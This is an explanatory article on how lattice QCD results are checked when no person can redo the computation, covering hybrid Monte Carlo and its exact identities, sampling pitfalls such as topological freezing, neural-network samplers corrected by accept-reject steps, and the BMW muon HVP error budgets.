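# Verifying scientific claims from AI when no human can redo the calculation: the example of lattice gauge theory

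## What a lattice calculation is and why nobody can redo it by hand

Lattice gauge theory is a method for computing the properties of subatomic particles by simulating the fields inside them on a grid of points in space and time. Its best-known form, lattice QCD, starts from quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the quarks and gluons that make up protons, neutrons and hundreds of other particles. Physicists use it to calculate masses, decay rates and similar quantities that cannot be worked out with pen and paper, and the best results have uncertainties below one per cent. The calculations run on supercomputers and involve so much arithmetic that no person could check it in a lifetime.

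The field therefore bears on what reason people can have, in physics and well beyond it, to believe a result whose derivation no person can follow. AI systems now produce many calculations and proofs, often faster than experts can read them. Lattice theorists have faced a version of this problem for more than four decades.

### A sum over every state of the field

At high energies quarks and gluons interact weakly, and theorists can write an answer as a series of ever smaller corrections. Inside a proton the interaction is strong and the series is useless. (An older theory of the nuclear force had already met this obstacle. Its coupling was about 15, where electromagnetism has 1/137, so the corrections came out larger than the first approximation, as Michael Creutz, who ran some of the first lattice simulations, recalls in *The Early Days of Lattice Gauge Theory*.)

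The remaining option is to evaluate the theory's defining formula directly. In quantum theory, a measurable quantity O is an average over every possible state U of the fields, with each state weighted according to a single number, its action S(U). In ordinary time the weight is an oscillating complex number. Lattice theorists switch to imaginary time, which turns the weight into exp(−S), a positive number they can treat as a probability. Briceño (2025) gives the steps in an introductory chapter. Stable particles have the same masses in either version, so the answer still describes the real world.

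A computer can handle the formula only if a state consists of finitely many numbers. In 1974 Kenneth Wilson proposed replacing continuous space-time by a four-dimensional grid, whose neighbouring points lie a distance a apart, the lattice spacing. The quark fields sit on the grid points and the gluon field on the links between neighbours. Each link carries a 3×3 matrix of complex numbers from the family that mathematicians call SU(3), and eight real numbers fix such a matrix. One complete assignment of matrices to links is a gauge configuration. The simplest gluon action multiplies the four matrices around each elementary square and adds up, over all the squares, a measure of how far the product is from the identity matrix. Theorists can do the sum over quark fields exactly, at the price of an extra factor in the weight, the determinant of a very large matrix. With that factor absorbed into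 S, the quantity to compute is

⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ dU O(U) exp(−S(U)),

where Z is the same integral without O, so that the weights add up to one.

This integral cannot be computed by brute force. Creutz counts the variables for a grid of ten points in each direction. It has 10,000 points and 40,000 links, which require 320,000 real numbers. Trying just two values for each number gives a sum of about 3.8 × 10⁹⁶³²⁹ terms. A computer adding one term per nanosecond since the universe began would have added only about 10²⁷. Faster machines do not help. Tomiya (2026), in *An introduction to lattice QCD with and without AI*, considers the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which has a peak speed of about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Even if it handled one term per operation, a sum over just 100 variables with ten values each would take more than 10⁶⁴ times the age of the universe.

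The way out is that almost all of these states hardly count. A state whose action lies 100 above that of a typical one has a relative weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Creutz compares the situation to a glass of beer. Its atoms have a huge number of possible arrangements, yet a dozen or so typical glasses are enough to learn everything important about beer. So the program draws N configurations at random, each with probability proportional to exp(−S), and the integral becomes a plain average:

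⟨O⟩ ≈ (1/N) [O(U₁) + O(U₂) + … + O(U_N)].

In practice, the program makes each configuration by altering the previous one, and it accepts or rejects each change so that configurations appear with the correct probabilities. For N independent samples, the error of the average shrinks as 1/√N regardless of the number of variables, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

To find a particle's mass, physicists choose O to be the product of two combinations of quark fields, a time t apart, that each have the particle's properties. *Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics*, a review for the Particle Data Group (Davies, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), shows why the average of this product falls off as exp(−mt) at large t. The rate at which it falls off is the particle's mass, m. Nobody could find the proton's mass by inspecting a single configuration, because the mass appears only in the average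 over many.

### From 7,776 grid points to hundreds of millions

Wilson's paper, "Confinement of Quarks", appeared in October 1974 and contained no simulation. Wilson used an expansion valid for strong coupling to show that the energy of a quark and an antiquark grows in proportion to the distance between them. No finite amount of energy could then separate them completely, which would explain why nobody had ever seen a quark alone. Franz Wegner had already published a simpler model with the same kind of symmetry, and Wilson later called lattice gauge theory "a discovery waiting to happen" in *The Origins of Lattice Gauge Theory*.

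The 1974 paper also had a flaw that checking the arithmetic would not have exposed. It used the obvious rule for putting quarks on the grid, which in four dimensions produces sixteen kinds of quark instead of the intended one. A simulation that followed this rule correctly would have computed the wrong theory. Tomiya finds no sign in the paper that Wilson had noticed the problem. The fix, an extra term in the action, came in lectures the following year.

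At first few people took the idea up, because they could not get numbers out of it. *Kenneth Wilson and lattice QCD* (Ukawa, 2015) dates the change to 1979 and 1980, when Creutz, Jacobs and Rebbi, and also Wilson, showed that a computer could estimate the averages. Creutz computed the force between two fixed quarks in a simplified theory with 2×2 matrices. In 1981 Weingarten, and separately Hamber and Parisi, published masses of particles made of quarks. These calculations were still small. In *50 Years of Quantum Chromodynamics* (2022), a physicist who started out with Weingarten recalls a grid of 6²×12×18 points and so few configurations that the group joked about knowing each one by name. That grid has 7,776 points and about 249,000 real variables.

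Quarks slowed progress for a long time because, to account for the determinant, a program must solve enormous systems of linear equations again and again, and each solution takes more computation as the quark mass falls. The real up and down quarks are very light, so groups simulated heavier ones and extrapolated, which added an often substantial uncertainty. Better algorithms and machines have largely removed that uncertainty. Davies and colleagues describe calculations at or very near the physical masses as increasingly the norm, and report that the largest grids now in use have 144³×288 and 160⁴ points.

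### The size of one calculation

The 2024 calculation by the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal collaboration (BMW) is a well-documented example. It concerned the hadronic vacuum polarisation (HVP), the largest contribution of quarks and gluons to the muon's magnetism. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) lists the ensembles, which are sets of configurations with the same parameters. They cover seven lattice spacings, from 0.1315 down to 0.0483 femtometres (fm). One femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, and the proton's radius is about 0.9 fm. The grids grow from 48³×64 points at the coarsest spacing to 128³×192 at the finest, so the simulated box stays about 6 fm wide. The listed counts add up to more than 23,000 configurations, including 5,017 on the finest grid.

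The number of real variables in one gluon field on that finest grid follows from the geometry:

- 128³ × 192 = 402,653,184 points
- × 4 links per point = 1,610,612,736 links
- × 8 numbers per link = 12,884,901,888 real variables

A person reading one number a second, day and night, would need just over 400 years to read a single configuration. At eight bytes a number, the 5,017 finished configurations take up about half a petabyte. To produce each one, the program has to solve a system of equations with about 1.2 billion unknowns many times (three unknowns for each grid point in BMW's way of writing the quarks).

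Even after all this work, the result is never exact. It has a statistical error, which comes from using a finite number of samples and shrinks as more are added. This error is easy to underestimate because each configuration resembles the one before it, so a thousand of them can hold much less information than a thousand independent ones. There is also a systematic error, which comes from the method itself and which a longer run does not remove. *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues, 2024) gives BMW's value, which includes a small contribution from measurements, as 715.1(2.5)(2.3)[3.4] × 10⁻¹⁰. The statistical error is 2.5, the systematic error is 2.3, and 3.4 is the square root of the sum of their squares.

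The grid is one source of systematic error. Its spacing, a, is a mathematical device and not a feature of nature, so a group computes the same quantity at several spacings and extrapolates to the continuum limit, the value the result approaches as a goes to zero. The leading error in BMW's calculation is proportional to a², so reducing the spacing from 0.064 fm to 0.048 fm cut it by nearly half.

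The finite size of the box is another source of error. Simulations usually join opposite faces of the box, so a pion, the lightest particle made of quarks, can travel around it and disturb the result. For the simplest quantities, this finite-volume effect shrinks exponentially as the box grows, and falls below one per cent at a width of roughly 5 to 6 fm. BMW needed greater precision, so it ran separate simulations in a box 11 fm wide to measure the effect.

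### Three ways of repeating a calculation

No person can check the arithmetic of a lattice calculation, whether by hand or by reading the output, but another group with enough time on a supercomputer can repeat the whole calculation. The obstacle is the amount of computing required. Boccaletti and colleagues report that the simulations at the new finest spacing took nearly as much computing as their entire 2020 calculation. According to Davies and colleagues, the computing needed to generate configurations with the standard algorithm grows as the number of grid points to the power 5/4. BMW's move from a 96³×144 grid to 128³×192 multiplied the number of points by 3.2 and, by this rule, the computing needed for each configuration by about 4.2.

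"Repeating" a calculation can also mean quite different things, and they do not expose the same mistakes.

One check is to rerun the same program with the same parameters. Bennett (2022) points out in *Status of reproducibility and open science in hep-lat in 2021* that if the random numbers start from the same seed, the rerun should in principle reproduce the published figures to the last byte. With a new seed, it should reproduce them within the statistical error. A rerun can reveal a hardware fault, an unlucky sample or a miscopied number, but not a mistake in the program, because the same mistake would occur again.

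Outsiders have seldom had the means to repeat a lattice calculation. Bennett surveyed all 1,229 papers that appeared in 2021 in the lattice section of the main physics preprint server. Of the 262 that generated new configurations, fewer than one in three named the software. Only two of the papers that had new numerical results and lattice theory as their primary subject published everything another researcher would need to repeat the data analysis. Bennett relied on keyword searches and a quick skim, and ignored anything published outside the preprint, so the survey may have missed some cases, though hardly enough to change the overall result. The omissions matter because codes differ in their normalisations and other unwritten conventions, so two correct codes can give different numbers from identical parameters.

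A second way is to reanalyse the same configurations, or the quantities measured on them, with different methods. This takes far fewer resources than a new simulation. *Sp(2N) Lattice Gauge Theories and Extensions of the Standard Model* (2023) gives such reanalysis as one reason for releasing full datasets. Several large collections of configurations are open to anyone through the International Lattice Data Grid, a sharing scheme dating from 2002. *Reproducibility and Open Science in Lattice Quantum Field Theory* (Bennett, Athenodorou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Anna Hasenfratz and co-workers released their data on a theory with twelve kinds of quark, and Bennett wrote a separate analysis of how the strength of the force changes with distance. The two analyses agreed qualitatively.

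Bennett turned half a dozen finished or nearly finished analyses into fully automatic ones and found inconsistencies in every one, either between the data and the text or between two presentations of the same data. The sample is small, and the authors could correct the errors. Still, the errors were in the last and smallest part of the work, which a person could in principle have checked, and had nothing to do with the billions of variables.

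Reanalysis has a blind spot of its own, the configurations. If the sampling program was wrong, every analysis of its output inherits the error.

The most demanding check is to recompute the quantity by another method, with new configurations, a different discretisation and preferably other people's code. Theorists can write QCD on a grid in infinitely many ways. Correct versions may disagree at any given lattice spacing, but they must all agree in the continuum limit. Comparing results in that limit simultaneously tests the sampling, the program and the rule for putting quarks on the grid. The second calculation takes about as much computing as the original, or more. If anyone had run a large simulation with Wilson's flawed 1974 rule, a rerun would have confirmed the answer, but a second group using a sound rule would have contradicted it.

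## Exact tests inside a single calculation

Lattice theorists look for mistakes within a calculation before anyone repeats it with other code. They can do this because theory gives exact values for certain quantities, even when the answer to the physical question is unknown. For example, if an average must equal 1 and the program returns 0.99 with an error of 0.001, something is wrong with the program. The most useful of these quantities comes from hybrid Monte Carlo (HMC), the algorithm used in most large lattice QCD simulations.

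### One step of hybrid Monte Carlo

The simplest sampling programs change one link at a time. With quarks in the theory this becomes far too slow, because the determinant depends on all the links at once. The work would grow as the square of the number of grid points, according to Lüscher's lectures, *Computational Strategies in Lattice QCD* (2010). HMC, which Simon Duane and three co-workers introduced in 1987, moves all the links together. It treats the gauge field as a mechanical system and gives each real variable in it a momentum π. The energy of this system is

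H(π, U) = ½ Σ π² + S(U),

so the action plays the part of potential energy. Neither the momenta nor the time in which the system moves has any physical meaning. They do no harm, because exp(−H) is a bell curve in π multiplied by the required weight exp(−S) in U. A program that samples pairs (π, U) in proportion to exp(−H), and then ignores π, has sampled U correctly.

One update has four steps, which Urbach (2017), in *Reversibility Violation in the Hybrid Monte Carlo Algorithm*, sets out as follows:

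1. Draw every momentum at random from a bell curve.
2. Let the momenta and links follow the equations of motion for a fixed time. The slope of the action pushes the momenta, and the momenta move the links. The computer does this in small steps of length ε, usually with the "leapfrog" rule: half a step for the momenta, a full step for the links, another half step for the momenta.
3. Compute ΔH, the change in H between the start and the end.
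4. Accept the new field with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)). Otherwise keep the old field and count it again.

Exact motion would conserve H, and the program would accept every proposal. Finite steps make ΔH differ from zero, and the fourth step corrects for this completely. To see why, call the starting point z and the end point z′. The probability of being at z and then accepting a move to z′ is proportional to

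exp(−H(z)) × min(1, exp(−[H(z′) − H(z)])) = min(exp(−H(z)), exp(−H(z′))).

The right-hand side stays the same when z and z′ change places. In a population that follows exp(−H), moves from z to z′ are therefore as frequent as moves from z′ to z, so the population keeps following exp(−H). *Monte Carlo Methods in Quantum Field Theory* (2007) gives the full proof, which requires the motion to be reversible and to preserve volume. Reversible means that flipping the momenta at the end and running the same steps again leads back to the start. Preserving volume means that a small cloud of starting points keeps its size, though its shape may change. Leapfrog has both properties at any step length, because each part of a step shifts one set of variables by an amount that depends only on the other set.

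Tomiya warns that a program must count the old field again after a rejection, because discarding rejected steps changes the chain and biases the result.

### An average that must equal one

Reversibility and volume preservation also yield an identity that a program can test while it runs. Let Z now stand for the integral of exp(−H), so that starting points follow the density exp(−H(z))/Z. The average of exp(−ΔH) over all proposals, including those that the program goes on to reject, is

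⟨exp(−ΔH)⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ dz exp(−H(z)) exp(−[H(z′) − H(z)])

= (1/Z) ∫ dz exp(−H(z′))

= (1/Z) ∫ dz′ exp(−H(z′)) = 1.

The step to the last line replaces z by z′ as the variable of integration. Reversibility allows this because each z′ then comes from exactly one z, and volume preservation makes dz equal to dz′. Physicists call the result Creutz's equality. The program already computes ΔH for the accept step, so the test takes almost no extra computation. According to *Hybrid Monte Carlo algorithm for the Double Exchange Model*, a deviation from 1 points to broken reversibility or to a chain that has not reached equilibrium.

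The identity also implies that when ΔH is small and roughly bell-shaped, its mean must be half its variance, since the average of exp(−ΔH) must be 1. Leapfrog's error in H on a single trajectory is proportional to ε², so the mean of ΔH must shrink as ε⁴. *Symplectic lattice gauge theories on Grid* (2023) used this as a further test of a new code, alongside Creutz's equality at five step lengths, on a small grid of 8⁴ points.

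Urbach measured how sensitive the identity is to errors by deliberately damaging a working program. The program simulated a simpler theory with 2×2 matrices and no quarks, and Urbach rounded the forces and links to a few significant digits during the motion. On a 16³×32 grid, the undamaged program gave an average of 1.00026 ± 0.00045. Rounding to four digits lowered the average to 0.99343 ± 0.00089, about seven standard errors below 1. The plaquette, a physical quantity that averages the product of links around an elementary square, did not reveal the damage. It was 0.602266 in the damaged run and 0.602264 in the undamaged one, with an error of 0.000003 on each.

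With three digits the average dropped to 0.174 ± 0.045, and the program accepted only 2 per cent of its proposals. Even then the plaquette looked roughly right, because the run had started from a sound configuration and hardly moved away from it. (The figure of 0.174 deserves some caution. The mean of ΔH was above 11, and at that size a few very rare trajectories dominate the average, so the quoted error is itself unreliable.)

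The derivation never uses the form of S, so the test has a serious weakness: it cannot detect a wrong action. If a programmer types a wrong coefficient into the action, the program correctly samples a different theory, and ⟨exp(−ΔH)⟩ still equals 1. Wilson's 1974 rule, with its sixteen kinds of quark, would also pass. The problem is fidelity, which is whether what a tool checked is the same as the claim it is meant to support.

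A mistake in the force has a different effect. If the programmer codes S correctly but gets its slope wrong, leapfrog still preserves volume and is still reversible, so the identity holds and the sampling is correct. Only the proposals get worse. A test of how ΔH scales with step size reveals the mistake, because ΔH no longer shrinks as ε⁴ when the steps get shorter. Together the two tests can show that the force matches the action, but not that either is the right one for QCD.

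### Checks on the parts

Trajectories are perfectly reversible only in exact arithmetic. The equations of motion are chaotic, so a rounding error in the sixteenth digit grows exponentially along the trajectory. To measure the effect, physicists run a trajectory forwards, flip the momenta, run it back and compare H with its starting value. *Higher representations on the lattice* (2008) reports such a test for a theory with quarks and found very small violations that did not depend on the step length. In Urbach's unaltered runs, the mismatch in H was typically around 10⁻¹⁰. The identity began to fail only when the mismatch reached about 0.1, and roughly a hundred trajectories are enough to measure the mismatch. Urbach left open whether the same threshold holds for full QCD.

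Quarks add another source of irreversibility, the huge systems of linear equations that the program solves at every step. The program can check these solutions, too, without knowing the right answer. It multiplies the proposed solution by the matrix and measures how far the product is from the required right-hand side. The solver in *Schwarz-preconditioned HMC algorithm for two-flavour lattice QCD* stops once this distance, called the residual, falls below a set fraction of the size of the right-hand side. One multiplication therefore tests the result of a long iteration with perhaps a billion unknowns. But a small residual does not guarantee an equally small error in the solution, and the gap between the two can widen as the quarks get lighter.

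To save time, programs often start each solve from the solution found a step earlier. The forward and backward runs then start from different guesses and compute slightly different forces, so the motion is reversible only if the solutions are effectively exact. *Instability in the Molecular Dynamics Step of Hybrid Monte Carlo* contrasts this with starting every solve from zero, which should keep the motion reversible even when the solutions are crude, because the same field then always gives the same force.

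Gauge invariance provides another test. QCD does not depend on how one labels the three colours of a quark, and one may choose the labels separately at every grid point. To run the test, one picks a random SU(3) matrix Ω at each point and replaces the link U from x to y by Ω(x) U Ω†(y), where Ω† is the inverse of Ω. This changes every link, but around a closed loop the added matrices cancel in pairs, and Briceño shows that the trace of the product stays the same. A correct program must therefore return the same action before and after, up to rounding. The test will usually detect a link taken from the wrong neighbour or multiplied in the wrong order, because these errors spoil the cancellation, but it will not detect a wrong coefficient in front of a whole loop.

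Ward identities are relations between different averages that follow from a symmetry of the theory. The proof resembles that of Creutz's equality, in that relabeling the variables of integration cannot change the integral. One Ward identity involves two averages of the sort that yield particle masses. Both fall steeply with the time t, but a particular ratio of them should stay constant and equal the quark mass. Schaefer, Sommer and Virotta (2010), in *Critical slowing down and error analysis in lattice QCD simulations*, extract a quark mass from this ratio by averaging over a range of t where it is level. Many ways of putting quarks on the grid break the symmetry slightly, so the ratio is constant only up to errors that vanish with the lattice spacing, which makes the test less sharp than one that must hold to the last digit.

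Finally, theorists can work out the answer on paper in certain limits. When the coupling is very strong, the parameter β that multiplies the gluon action is close to zero and the links are almost independent random matrices. For SU(3), the plaquette, scaled so that its largest value is 1, must then approach β/18. At the opposite limit, setting every link to the identity matrix switches the interaction off, and a formula gives the motion of the free quarks. Lüscher shows that for some free fields a program can draw independent samples without a Markov chain.

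Wilson's mistake also shows up in the free limit. Tomiya traces it to the rule for derivatives, which turns a momentum p into sin(ap)/a. This is zero at p = 0, as it should be, and again at p = π/a. Two zeros in each of four directions make 2⁴ = 16 kinds of quark. A physicist would discover the extra quarks only by comparing the program with a single quark in continuous space-time, because the program would agree perfectly with a grid formula derived from the same faulty rule.

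### A proposer that nobody has to trust

HMC moves the field by an approximate rule and still samples the exact distribution. Nicholas Metropolis and co-workers had introduced the underlying idea in 1953, and W. K. Hastings generalised it in 1970. Let p(x) be the desired probability of state x. Any device may propose a new state x′, and it does so with probability q(x′). The program accepts with probability

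min[1, p(x′) q(x) / (p(x) q(x′))].

Only ratios of p appear, so the program never needs the unknown factor Z.

Suppose there are two states, A with a correct probability of 0.8 and B with 0.2. A bad proposer suggests A only 30 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent, whatever the current state. From B, the program accepts every suggestion of A, so it moves from B to A with probability 0.3. From A, it accepts B with probability (0.2 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.107, so it moves from A to B with probability 0.7 × 0.107 = 0.075. In the long run, the program must move from A to B as often as from B to A. This happens when A is 0.3/0.075 = 4 times as common as B, which is exactly the correct ratio of 0.8 to 0.2.

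Bad proposals slow the calculation but do not bias the result. If the proposer suggests A only 1 per cent of the time, the two probabilities of moving become 0.01 and 0.0025. Their ratio is still 4, so the answer is still right, but the chain changes state so seldom that it needs about 37 times as many steps for the same accuracy.

This protection has conditions. If the program believes that the 30:70 proposer is 50:50, it uses a wrong q in the formula, and the share of A settles at 63 per cent instead of 80. And if the proposer never suggests A at all, a chain that starts in B stays there for ever. Its output is perfectly steady, its apparent statistical error is zero, and its answer is wrong. So the accept step can filter an untrusted proposer as long as the program computes p and q correctly and the proposer reaches every state that matters. (Proof assistants, which check every step of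 a formal proof no matter who or what wrote it, rest on a similar division of labour.)

### Errors that pass

All these guarantees assume that the random numbers are truly random. Computers produce them by a fixed rule, which can leave patterns in the numbers. In 1992 Alan Ferrenberg, David Landau and Joanna Wong published a paper on this problem, subtitled *Hidden errors from "good" random number generators*. They simulated the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of magnets that each point up or down, whose exact energy is known. They used the Wolff algorithm, which grows a cluster of aligned magnets through a series of random decisions and then flips the whole cluster. In theory the algorithm is exact. Yet with a well-regarded generator, which made each number by combining two earlier ones, the energy differed from the exact value by far more than the statistical error. A simpler generator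 with a worse reputation gave a more accurate energy.

Rerunning the simulation with the same generator would have produced the wrong energy again. Large faults in the random numbers would probably disturb Creutz's equality, because they would distort the momenta, but a subtle correlation might not. The three physicists found the error because they had an exact answer to compare with, which nobody has for QCD. Lüscher recommends a generator called ranlux. Its rule derives from a strongly chaotic system, so there is some theoretical reason to expect its numbers to behave as random.

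The other failure is more common in lattice QCD, and it resembles the chain that never leaves state B. Gluon fields have a number called the topological charge, Q, which counts how often the field winds around itself. In continuous space-time, Q is a whole number, and no smooth change to the field can alter it. This rule does not hold on a coarse grid, so the simulation moves easily between values of Q. As the grid spacing shrinks, barriers rise between regions with different Q, and an algorithm that moves in small steps rarely crosses them, a problem physicists call topological freezing.

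They measure it with the autocorrelation time τ, which indicates how long the chain remembers its past. The squared error of an average over N configurations is the variance of the quantity times 2τ/N, so the chain yields about one independent sample for every 2τ steps. Each quantity has its own τ. Schaefer and colleagues measured it for Q² and for a smoothed version of the plaquette in SU(3) theory without quarks, in boxes about 2.2 fm wide:

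| Lattice spacing (fm) | τ for Q² | τ for the smoothed plaquette |
|---|---|---|
| 0.140 | 5.9 ± 0.5 | 30 ± 5 |
| 0.093 | 43 ± 9 | 46 ± 10 |
| 0.070 | 178 ± 54 | 42 ± 7 |
| 0.047 | 2,453 ± 959 | 55 ± 5 |

At a third of the spacing, τ for Q² was about 400 times as long, while τ for the plaquette barely changed. A group that monitored only the plaquette would have concluded that its simulation was running very well. The same slowness can affect other quantities without showing clearly. For the mass of a meson made of two charm quarks, the correlation dropped quickly at first and then had a long, faint tail, which accounted for about half of τ.

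An ordinary error analysis can miss the problem because it estimates τ from the run itself. If the chain's memory is longer than the run, the data contain no sign of it. At very small spacings, the wait for a change in Q can exceed the longest feasible simulation, according to *New simulation strategies for lattice gauge theory* (2016). The chain provably converges eventually, but Lüscher points out that the proven upper bounds on the time this takes are astronomically large. In that respect, he writes, lattice simulations remain "an empirical science to some extent".

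Physicists watch Q², the quantity most likely to reveal the problem. Schaefer and colleagues proposed taking the longest memory time seen in any quantity and adding a matching tail to the error estimates of all the others. This makes the estimates more cautious but still assumes that someone has found the slowest quantity. A more direct remedy is to leave the box open in the time direction instead of joining its ends. *Non-perturbative computation of the strong coupling constant on the lattice* (2015) explains that Q then need not be a whole number, and the barriers disappear. *Scale setting for Nf=3+1 QCD* (2020) used open boundaries, and Q moved freely even at the finest spacing. Open boundaries make the analysis more complicated, because the edges disturb the field near them.

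### Neural networks as proposers

The accept step works with any proposer that meets its conditions, so physicists have tried neural networks as proposers, hoping to cross the barriers. A normalising flow is a network that turns simple random numbers into a gauge field through a chain of reversible transformations. Because the transformations are reversible, the program can compute q, the probability with which the network produces a given field. Training adjusts the network until q is close to the desired distribution, and this can be done without existing configurations.

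Tomiya describes an early success by Gurtej Kanwar and co-workers, who studied a two-dimensional theory on a 16×16 grid where each link is a single angle. At the finest spacing they studied, τ for Q was about 15,000 with HMC and about 10 with the flow. They estimated that the flow was 1,500 times as efficient for quantities that depend on Q. Real QCD is much harder. Ryan Abbott and co-workers included quarks in four dimensions, but on a grid of only 4⁴ points. Their 65,000 configurations carried as much information as about 6,500 independent ones, and the results agreed with HMC.

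*Sampling SU(N) gauge theory on a 2D lattice from independent plaquettes* (2026) shows how much can depend on the exact correction. Its method gives each configuration a weight proportional to p/q, which serves the same purpose as accepting or rejecting. On 2×2 grids, the network's uncorrected output differed from HMC by up to 34 standard errors. With the weights, none of the 64 quantities compared differed by more than about 2.1 standard errors. These are toy grids, but the results show that a trained network can be badly wrong by itself and still give correct results after the correction.

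The correction cannot make up for regions that the network never samples. Tomiya notes that the usual training method does not directly penalise such gaps, and that a good average acceptance rate does not rule them out. Results can also be wrong if a finite run reaches every region but samples them in the wrong proportions. In a two-dimensional theory where HMC was stuck, a diffusion model, another kind of generative network, moved freely between values of Q, but its estimate of the average of Q² began to go wrong as the lattice spacing shrank well below the one used in training.

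In *Ergodic topology sampling toward the continuum with Stochastic Normalizing Flows*, Bonanno, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2026) judge that plain normalising flows are not yet a practical alternative to standard methods for state-of-the-art calculations in four dimensions, because training takes too much computation as the grid grows. They use a hybrid instead. An ordinary simulation runs with a small opening in the boundary, through which Q can change. The program then closes the opening in up to 1,600 small stages, alternating ordinary Monte Carlo updates with trained transformations, and computes a weight that removes any bias. The trained transformations make the procedure about three times as efficient.

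*Machine learning for four-dimensional SU(3) lattice gauge theories*, an overview from April 2026, reported runs of this approach on grids of up to 34⁴ points. By October, Bonanno and colleagues had reached 50⁴ points and a grid spacing of about 0.03 fm, still without quarks. The computation they needed grew roughly as the spacing to the power −3.6, compared with about −7 for a standard algorithm that updates one link at a time. The new method needs more computation than the standard one at spacings down to about 0.048 fm, and less below about 0.038 fm.

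They also compared their values for the average of Q² per unit volume with an extrapolation from coarser grids, where standard simulations do not yet freeze. The values lay within 2.5 standard errors of the extrapolated curve, with uncertainties of about 4.5 per cent at most spacings and 9 per cent at the finest.

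## Error budgets and what they leave out

A program can pass every exact test and still give an inaccurate answer, because it simulates a finite box, on a grid with finite spacing, for a finite time. Lattice groups estimate each of the remaining errors separately and publish them in a list called an error budget. BMW's work on the HVP is a good example because the collaboration computed the same quantity in 2017, 2020 and 2024 and sorted its errors under the same five headings each time.

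*Leading hadronic contribution to the muon magnetic moment from lattice QCD* (Borsanyi, Fodor and colleagues, 2020) gives the figures below for 2017 and 2020, and Boccaletti and colleagues give those for 2024. All figures except those in the row on physical inputs are in units of 10⁻¹⁰. The HVP is about 715 in these units.

| Source of error | 2017 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 7.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
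| Finite volume | 13.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Continuum extrapolation | 8.0 | 4.1 | under 2.3 |
| Physical inputs (error of the length scale) | per-cent level | 0.4% | 0.28% |
| Isospin breaking | 5.1 | 1.4 | slightly over 1.4 |
| Total | about 19 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

The squared total error is the sum of the squares of the individual errors, so the largest ones dominate. In 2017 the finite-volume error alone made up about half of the squared total, so reducing any other error would have done little to lower the total.

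### How BMW reduced its errors

A program computes the HVP by calculating how strongly the electric currents of quarks at two times, t apart, are correlated, multiplying the correlation by a known weight, and adding up the results over all t. The statistical noise grows exponentially with t, so most of the statistical error comes from large t. In 2020 BMW began using an exact treatment of the part of the quarks' motion that matters most at long distances, which can make the result about ten times as accurate. In 2024 it added configurations and replaced the contribution from beyond t = 2.8 fm, less than 5 per cent of the total, with a value derived from particle-physics measurements, 27.59 ± 0.52. The overall statistical error still rose slightly, probably because the new analysis allowed more flexible fits, which let more noise through.

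To estimate this error with the jackknife method, BMW divides each ensemble into 48 blocks, repeats the whole analysis 48 times with a different block left out each time, and calculates the error from the spread of the results. Because successive configurations are correlated, each block typically holds ten or more of them, which is longer than the autocorrelation time of any quantity in the analysis.

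The finite-volume error shrank mainly because of the 11 fm box. Boccaletti and colleagues start with the result from the usual box, 6.272 fm wide, and add the difference between it and the result from the large box (10.752 fm), which is 8.94. They take the small remainder from chiral perturbation theory, an approximate theory of pions at low energy. The full correction is 9.31 ± 0.88, nearly three times the error bar of the final result. The effect should shrink roughly as exp(−mL), where m is the pion's mass and L is the width of the box, so it should be about 21 times smaller in the large box. The estimates from chiral perturbation theory do fall by that factor, from 8.97 to 0.43. Calculated to one order lower, the same theory gives only 6.90 for the smaller box, so a group that relied on that estimate without a large box for comparison would have been more than 2 units off.

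A simulation has no built-in unit of length, so it needs physical inputs. The program gives every result as a ratio or a multiple of the lattice spacing, and physicists find the spacing in femtometres by computing a quantity that experimenters have measured and comparing the two values. A 1% error in the spacing causes an error of roughly 2% in the HVP. In 2020 BMW set the spacing using the mass of the Ω baryon, a particle made of three strange quarks, and later switched to the decay rate of the pion. Because the other errors have shrunk, uncertainty in the spacing is now the largest systematic error in the calculation.

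Isospin breaking is the difference between up and down quarks, which have slightly different masses and different electric charges. BMW's main simulations give the two quarks the same mass and leave out electromagnetism, and the group then computes corrections. In 2017 it only estimated them. The four main corrections in the 2024 calculation are 7.06, −4.39, −1.86 and −1.00. They add up to −0.2, but their errors do not cancel and combine to about 1.4. This is the one error that BMW knowingly allowed to grow when it switched from the Ω mass to the pion's decay rate. The isospin corrections to the decay rate are less certain, but the switch reduced other errors by more.

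That leaves the continuum extrapolation, the largest error in 2020. Most of it came from BMW's way of writing quarks, which produces four copies of each quark and divides out the surplus. On a coarse grid the copies are not quite identical, and some pions come out too heavy. BMW corrected for this with two different models and counted the difference between the answers as an error. It was 3.8 in 2020 and 0.9 in 2024, after the group had added a finer grid and begun to extrapolate short and long time separations independently. (The table gives only an upper limit for 2024, because 2.3 is the systematic error from all sources together.)

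### Extrapolating to zero spacing

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a quantity depends on the lattice spacing, in femtometres, as

Q = 100 − 300a² + 10⁴a⁴.

A group that does not know this formula runs simulations at a = 0.12 and a = 0.09 and gets 97.75 and 98.23. It knows that the leading error is proportional to a², so it draws a straight line in a² through the two points and gets 98.83 at a = 0, where the true answer is 100. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so the group cannot detect the error from these data. It can with a third simulation at a = 0.06, which gives 99.05 where the line gives 98.56. Adding an a⁴ term and fitting the curve to all three points gives exactly 100 at a = 0.

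The straight line through results at two spacings, a₁ and a₂, is off by 10⁴a₁²a₂² when extrapolated to zero spacing. Halving both spacings would make this error sixteen times smaller, which is why groups use so much computing time on finer grids.

Real points have statistical errors, and nobody knows in advance how many terms matter. BMW fits its results to

A₀ + A₂a²αₛ^γ + A₄a⁴ + A₆a⁶,

where A₀ is the continuum value. The factor αₛ is the strength of the strong force at a distance of about a, and it changes slowly with the spacing. Theory predicts that some power γ of it multiplies the a² term, but nobody has worked out which power applies to BMW's discretisation, so the group tries six values from 0 to 2.5. It also tries leaving out the a⁶ term, or both higher terms, and discarding up to three of the coarsest spacings. Stokes and colleagues add the rule that a fit must always have at least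 one more spacing than it has parameters, which excludes the two-point line above. Further terms correct for quark masses that are slightly off.

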